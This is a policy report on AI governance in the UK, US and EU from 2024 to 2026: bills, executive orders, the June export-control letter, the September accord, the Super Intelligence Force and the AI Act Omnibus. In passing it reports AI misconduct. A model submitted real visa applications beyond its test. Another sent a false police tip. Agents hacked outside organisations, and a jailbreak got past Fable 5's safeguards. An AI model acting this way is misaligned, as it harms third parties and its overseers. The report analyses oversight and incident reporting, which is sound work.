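In February 2024 the Conservative government conceded that AI would eventually need binding requirements, but said it would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation*, 2024). Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and won the general election that July.

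No government bill followed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that consultation on the planned bill had reportedly slipped into the next year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness feared that it would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT. That concern is fair for everyday harms such as discrimination, but a narrow bill could still be valuable for frontier AI, because existing regulators have at least some authority over how businesses use today's chatbots and almost none over how a developer tests its next model.

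Individual members of Parliament have tried to fill the gap with their own bills, which seldom become law without government support. Lord Holmes proposed an AI Authority that would monitor how well the whole regulatory framework was working (Holmes, 2025, *AI Regulation Report 2*). This would give one of the central function's jobs a basis in statute. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest of several that seek to curb or control AI development.

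The most substantial call for legislation came on 14 September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* found that British law applies to AI mainly once somebody uses it, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. The committee said that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those that posed an unacceptable risk. This is accurate for general-purpose models but too sweeping for some products, since a self-driving car needs government authorisation.

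The committee wants a single independent body, established by statute, to oversee AI companies. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, this body would set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, and people could go to it with concerns about AI. Everyone in the supply chain, from the designer of a model to the business using it, would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those with more influence over a serious risk. The committee also proposes prohibiting some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). It would leave the details to a public consultation.

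The ICO was more confident in the existing law. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The ICO is well placed to judge, since data protection law already applies to developers that train models on personal data. But its answer covered only its own field. If a model helped somebody break into a computer network but its training involved no misuse of personal data, the ICO would have no reason to intervene.

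The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported his argument that, in a sector moving this fast, a wait-and-see approach means noticing growing risks late rather than building the capacity to deal with them. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitment from ministers.

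## The White House and frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

While British ministers put off legislating for AI, American presidents acted repeatedly, mostly without Congress. President Biden imposed a reporting requirement on developers, and President Trump revoked it. Trump's administration later offered developers a voluntary review, abruptly cut off foreign access to two models, and obtained safety pledges from six companies.

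| Date | Action | Legal basis | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Defense Production Act, plus emergency economic powers for its cloud provisions | Duty to report on the most powerful models |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | The president's power to revoke earlier orders | Reporting duty ends |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | General presidential authority and agencies' existing powers | No new duty; challenges to state AI laws |
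| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | General presidential authority | Voluntary review before release |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Ban on foreign access to two models |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None needed for a voluntary pledge | Four safety commitments |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Authority over the executive branch | None; changes official vocabulary |
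| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement, later a charter | Demand for immediate incident reports |

### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

Biden's order required developers of certain "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government on their work and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that these requirements would probably not apply to most AI systems, because they covered only models that posed a serious security risk and met certain technical conditions. The main condition was training that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

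Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised this use of the Act and noted that worries about discrimination and job losses had also driven the order. The reporting duty had a clearer link to defence, since it applied to models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

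Other parts of the order needed other legal bases. According to the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department could use emergency economic powers to make rules on foreign customers who rent computing power from American cloud companies. The order also used federal money as leverage by directing agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework. It merely "encouraged" independent regulators to take part.

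Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He notified Congress two months later, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), because the order had drawn on emergency powers. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it, so the reporting requirement ended with the order after 448 days.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the new administration discarded a tool designed to reveal the kinds of risk that later alarmed it. This criticism is fair, although nobody can know whether the reports would have revealed the weakness that caused the trouble in June 2026.

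### Pressure on the states, and a voluntary review

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Order 14365, as printed in the Federal Register, relies on lawsuits, federal funding and the powers of federal agencies. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and she announced one 29 days after the order. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also told the president's advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt conflicting state laws, except those on certain subjects, including child safety.

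The order also gave instructions to the chairs of two independent agencies. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission "shall" consider a national reporting standard for AI models, and the chair of the FTC "shall" issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides certain state laws. Biden had only encouraged independent agencies to act. Six months after Trump's order, *Trump v. Slaughter* made such instructions much harder for FTC commissioners to ignore.

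The administration's attitude to frontier models changed as the models got better at hacking. Trump postponed an order on them in May 2026 and signed it on 2 June. Under Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the government would develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and set a capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to select those partners.

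The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wanted to see advanced models early without setting up a formal approval process.

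The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find a problem. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the software vulnerability clearinghouse it was supposed to form. The government would also store sensitive details of the models, which could attract attackers. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help design a pathogen.

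One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The government could still restrict a model under a different law, and did so ten days later.

### The June letter

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

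The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers under the 2018 Act. The regulations cover "technology" as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending an "is informed" letter, without first seeking public comment. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

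Whether using a model counts as an export is harder to settle. Suppose an engineer in Paris asks Fable 5 to find a flaw in some software. The question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back. What, if anything, has the company exported? Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. They fit the idea of exported technology best, but they never leave the servers. Controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not the engineer in Paris. It might even keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem.
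- The answer. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and that could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. Most answers contain nothing of the kind, so this reading supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop the dangerous ones.
- Access itself. Then every foreign session would be an export. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote access.

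The House bill is evidence against the broadest reading, because Congress would hardly need to add a power the department already had. This evidence is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule, which left the department with less specific law to rely on.

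The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and had imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

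The Commerce Department lifted the controls about eighteen days after sending the letter. That left no live order for a court to review, and the meaning of "export" is still unsettled.

### Presidential regulation

*Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman's article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, helps to explain these events. It describes how a president can regulate companies directly, bypassing both Congress and the agencies. Congress has delegated broad powers to the president as well as to agencies, and the Constitution gives the president authority over foreign affairs and national security. Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish this direct regulation from "presidential administration", in which the president tells an agency how to use the agency's own powers.

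Presidential regulation is quick because the president is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act and can cut short the usual negotiations between departments. Judges also review it less closely, partly because they defer to presidents on foreign affairs. Meyer and Sitaraman expect it to spread because Congress is gridlocked, both parties have come to accept wider presidential power, and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. On this account, *Loper Bright* may shift power from agencies to the White House as well as to judges, because a president who can't rely on an agency's reading of an old statute has more reason to turn to a security power instead.

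They judge the result less transparent, less accountable and less stable than either legislation or ordinary agency rules. They cite Biden's regulation of AI producers, and his reporting duty is a straightforward example of the practice. The duty was fairly transparent, since anyone could read the order, but it was ended with one signature.

The June letter fits less exactly. The Commerce Department sent it, probably under a power Congress gave the department, so its form is closer to presidential administration. But it had most of the features that concern Meyer and Sitaraman. It took effect within hours, rested on national security and involved no public procedure.

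It also did badly on all three of their criteria. The public learned about the letter's requirements from the company that received it. Outsiders could not check the government's account of the jailbreak or compare it with a published standard. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. That made favouritism difficult to rule out, especially as the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the company was fighting the decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. This does not prove a political motive, but a published standard would have given Anthropic a basis for appeal.

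The instability also worried foreign governments. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the decision "baffling" and said some allies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". One week before the letter, Trump had signed a national security memorandum directing American agencies to make sure no supplier could cut them off from an AI system they relied on. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic cut off American allies in this way.

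The government may still have been right to act, despite Meyer and Sitaraman's criticism. If Sacks's account was accurate, a dangerous model was already on sale, and a rulemaking would have taken months or years. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued a few days earlier that the government should be able to block a model found to pose unacceptable risks. He wanted the decision to draw on third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if the government means to switch models on and off. A statute could still allow a same-day emergency order, provided officials had to publish their reasons soon afterwards and a judge could review them.

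### The accord of September 2026

Order 14409 set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary review. The administration drew up a framework that month but did not publish it. The benchmarks are also classified, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government asks to see it. The test questions are kept secret for good reasons, since developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. These reasons apply less strongly to the procedure or to a list of participating companies.

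On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes the president as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also called the accord "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

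- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or gaining access they should not have.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

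The accord covers training as well as release, so it is broader than the June order. Its weakness is that no agency can penalise a company for breaking the commitments unless they become law, which the accord says may make sense "over time". Biden brokered similar voluntary promises in 2023, when the models were much weaker.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December they were to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, so early audits could measure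 each company mainly against its own policies. This is still quick progress for an agreement signed in September, and much faster than the FAA's rule on safety management systems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but their promise to the president does not exempt them from competition law. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise competition concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

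Executive Order 14434, signed the same day, directed the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law permits. It did not change agencies' powers or developers' duties, but it called for a draft legal definition of the new term within 60 days. If Congress adopted a definition that differed from the existing one, it could change which systems a law covers. Trump has since pushed for the term's use outside the government. On 28 November he said that the SEC would soon make it mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

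### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

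According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to the president. The report would therefore be due in mid-February 2027. The members also decided to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. A White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

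The administration has not defined what the Force can do to a company. The Force's leaders told developers that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but announced no penalty. The Force coordinates, like the committee that the Reagan White House set up for biotechnology, but its members have more power of their own. Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue companies. The Justice Department created its own task force in October to organise AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that this task force acts as the department's main contact with the Force. It also takes over the work of the task force set up in January under the order against state laws.

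A developer therefore has reasons to cooperate even where no rule obliges it to. It may want government contracts, or fear an investigation or another letter like the one in June. This pressure can be effective, but it gives a company little idea of what it must do to stay out of trouble.

### Incident reporting

The Force's clearest project is a system for reporting incidents, which began with a case from Anthropic. Between May and August 2026, an AI model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

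The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and at its first meeting it put Michael in charge of designing the process. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sets out the terms used in those practices. A "control incident" happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the primary cause. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

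These definitions cover much that older reporting rules would miss, including the visa applications, which involved neither a conventional break-in nor a failed service. The agencies also ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and to find the root cause of an incident and strengthen controls before the system resumes work. They opened channels for reporting near-misses too, which NHTSA had declined to collect for automated vehicles.

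In another Anthropic incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Even if Anthropic had met a short reporting deadline that ran from discovery, as NHTSA's does, the police would have had the false tip for about two months. Reporting rules for AI therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor what agents do.

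Hoefer points out that a candid report, showing what failed and what engineers knew, would also be useful to a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA, which can't punish them. The official whom the Force assigned to design its system works for a department that blacklisted one of the main developers, and the Justice Department has a task force to coordinate prosecutions. Companies may report events others are likely to discover anyway and say less about near-misses.

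Clayton has said the Force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). Mandatory reporting would probably require a statute or another use of powers like the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting requirement, since revoked.

### What became of the federal testing body

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST after Biden's order. In 2024 the institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It tested models under these agreements alongside its British counterpart. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing the results.

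The institute survived when Trump revoked the order because the agreements were voluntary and NIST has its own statute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in September both companies said they were still working with it on security testing.

CAISI lost influence when the White House began to take frontier risks more seriously. Order 14409 gave the NSA the decision about which models to review, and put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the framework. NIST had only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, and BGR found that the May draft had left the secretary out. CAISI lost its director in July. None of the accord's four commitments requires a company to submit a model to CAISI.

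The NSA has a good claim to lead on cyberattacks, because it knows classified methods that a civilian institute might not. But because it works mostly in secret, it will find it harder to build the testing standards that the accord will need and that outside auditors can use. NIST still has a part in that work through the October practices on incidents, which it published jointly with the NSA. The Congressional Research Service found that Order 14409 left unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources.

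### The administration's case

The administration argues that the United States is in a race for AI supremacy and will lose if companies have to follow too many rules. Order 14365 claims that a patchwork of 50 state regimes is especially hard on start-ups, and that some state laws could force models to give false answers. The administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which it accepts Congress would have to enact. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a continuation of this policy, which began when the administration removed Biden's "overreaching" rules.

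Officials argue that they will learn more about safety by cooperating with developers than by compelling them. Clayton wants a candid exchange that keeps the government informed at each step without holding developers back. He also rejects the idea that a company can blame an autonomous system for the system's actions: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He says the government should be "the cop on the beat".

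Some evidence supports this. Anthropic reported the visa applications without waiting for a reporting rule, and six rival companies accepted outside auditors within months of the summer's incidents, while Congress was still considering bills. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to correct while nobody knows which tests work best.

The argument is weaker for a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Police enforce laws that others wrote and that suspects can read, but the Force has not yet said which laws it would enforce against a developer that hides an incident. With the June letter, the administration showed that it can act forcefully against a single company, but it did so after the model had reached the public. A developer that declines the voluntary review can still release its next model without showing it to anyone in the federal government.

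## The European Union: the AI Act and its first amendment

The European Union has passed a general AI law, which Britain and the United States lack. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states and covers everything from software that sorts job applications to the largest language models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on it. Because a large part of the Act could not start on schedule, they amended it for the first time in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

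### The timetable

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with how people use AI. It would have banned a few practices and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems, but it had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can put to many uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the Council were still working on the text, and in the negotiations that followed they added a chapter on these models. The Commission chose what it calls a progressive roll-out, in which different parts of the Act apply on different dates.

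| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual images begin |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
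| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models late, but these rules will apply more than two years before the main high-risk duties. The response lag from ChatGPT's release until the Commission could enforce the model rules was three years and eight months. If the new dates hold, the high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

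### How the Act tries to stay current

Legislators knew that AI would change faster than they could rewrite the Act, so they gave the Commission several ways to update it.

One is a threshold based on computing power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, a tenth of the figure in Biden's revoked order. A common estimate of training compute is

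C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10²⁵ and crosses it, though users might not notice any difference.

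The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In May 2026, 21 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ operations and described it as "currently under review". The delay matters less because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. That figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which it can revise without consulting the legislature.

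The code of practice has been more useful so far. The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the code explains how to meet them. Independent experts started drafting it in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the member states then accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the same duties. The process took about ten months, while the FDA took almost two years to turn its new power over change control plans into final guidance.

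Technical standards for high-risk systems have been much slower. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They were late, and companies facing the high-risk duties did not know in enough detail what to build or test.

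The Act also requires regular reviews, including yearly checks of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act, but a new ban requires a new law. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators justified the bans by citing the spread of such systems since 2024. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images from its Grok tool. The new bans took effect within eleven months of the start of that investigation.

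### The Omnibus: a failure or a correction?

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The final text was published on 24 July, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start.

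These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. Their developers gained 16 months to comply, while makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, gained a year.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards and other guidance were not ready, and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) found that by April 2025, four months before the deadline, most member states (19 by its list) had taken no official legislative steps to appoint an authority.

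The EU's timetable depended on work by standards bodies and 27 governments, and neither finished in time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned the final dates nine days before that deadline. People rejected by a faulty recruitment system must wait until December 2027, and possibly longer, for the Act's main protections. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that escape the new duties.

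In the EU's favour, its legislature noticed the problem and fixed it in 250 days, after spending more than three years on the original Act. By comparison, USDA has been trying to revise its rule on engineered organisms since 2004. The Omnibus also left most of the Act in place, and The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause. But METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for AI time horizons, and at that rate they double 2.8 times in 250 days. Amending the Act at that speed can fix a timetable but is too slow to respond to each new generation of models.

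The Act may also be less adaptable than the speed of the Omnibus suggests. Postponing a duty is about the easiest amendment to pass, since companies want more time and unready authorities need it. The bans on sexual images are better evidence of adaptability because they added duties, although few politicians would defend the apps they target. Nobody has yet tested whether the EU could impose a costly new duty on frontier developers in eight months.

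The new dates could also slip. The Commission had wanted to tie them partly to the arrival of standards, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the final law's timeline as fixed. That gives companies certainty, but the same problem could recur if the standards are late again. The Commission also has deadlines to meet, including one in August 2027 for guidance on how to combine the Act with existing product rules. It has started some of this work early, publishing a draft template in November 2026 for the fundamental-rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

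### Sectoral regulators inside the statute

The Act relies heavily on regulators that predate it. A medical device with high-risk AI goes through the assessment that EU medical-device law already requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. Very little of the Act applies directly to aircraft, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA has been drafting its own AI specifications.

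The Omnibus, the first amendment to the AI Act, returned some AI regulation to sectoral law. It moved machinery from the Act's arrangement for medical devices to its arrangement for aviation. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It must also identify cases in which other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and can limit the Act's overlapping requirements in those cases.

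The AI Act led to an argument over who should oversee AI in banking. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and has its own requirements for their models. In February 2024 a policy-maker warned that the Commission's new role could conflict with those requirements (Clancy, 2024, *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*). The concern was reasonable, because one authority could judge a bank's credit model under the AI Act while another judged the same model as a source of financial risk.

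The Act makes national financial supervisors responsible for high-risk AI that banks use in financial services. The Commission's AI Office alone normally supervises a system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but the Omnibus makes an exception that leaves a bank's own high-risk system with the financial supervisor. This exception doesn't cover a system that the bank buys from a model developer. The AI Office then supervises the developer, while the bank's supervisor looks at how the bank uses the system. That division makes sense, but the two authorities will have to share what they learn, since a fault may lie in the model or in the way the bank has set it up.

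For most other AI systems, each country decides who enforces the Act. Parisini and Dervishaj compare national plans by how centralised they are, whether they use existing or new bodies, and whether each body covers one sector or many. Cyprus planned to make its communications regulator the main authority and the contact point for the EU, with its data protection commissioner covering matters close to the commissioner's existing work.

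Ireland, by contrast, chose a distributed model with 15 competent authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). These include the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, so a company often deals with a regulator it already knows. The Irish government also planned a national AI office to coordinate the authorities, give them access to shared technical experts and act as the contact point.

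The Irish plan resembles the British arrangement of sectoral regulators and a central function, except that Irish regulators enforce statutory duties backed by fines, whereas British regulators received principles that they could set aside. Both countries have the same difficulty with expertise. The Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Parisini and Dervishaj expect the authorities to struggle to compete with private employers for such people. Fifteen Irish regulators each trying to hire a full team would struggle more than a single regulator would, so the shared experts may be the most important part of the plan.

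It is too early to say which national model works best. Parisini and Dervishaj studied laws, resolutions and official announcements, not inspections or penalties, and the main duties for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect.

### One office for general-purpose models

The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. It can test models, demand information, require changes and impose penalties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

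Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

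This half of the Act kept to its timetable partly because it needed fewer people to agree. The Commission had only a few dozen developers to supervise and did not have to wait for 27 governments to appoint authorities. Experts could also finish a code sooner than formal standards could be written for products ranging from recruitment software to lifts. But the comparison makes the AI Office look somewhat better than it should, because the Office did not have to enforce anything in its first year. Many of the model duties also let developers design their own procedures, whereas the maker of a high-risk system has to prove that a particular product meets set requirements.

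The Omnibus extended the office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI within very large online platforms and search engines. In these cases the office can enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. But the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their training and testing in the United States. To examine that work, the office will depend on the documents and access it can demand remotely.

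The office's position inside the Commission also affects its independence. The Commission negotiates with the United States on trade and technology, so a decision to fine an American developer could become part of those negotiations, whereas a national regulator's decision might not. The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but the amount still depends on the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

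### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office had evidence of a problem before its powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations before announcing them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were already considering a more formal follow-up.

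When enforcement started on 2 August 2026, the office opened three channels for outside information. According to Help Net Security, members of the public can complain about AI systems but have to identify themselves, while people who work with a developer can report anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer through a separate channel. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for frontier AI, because an employee may know about a failed internal test that no customer would see. The office can also get technical advice from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

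The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

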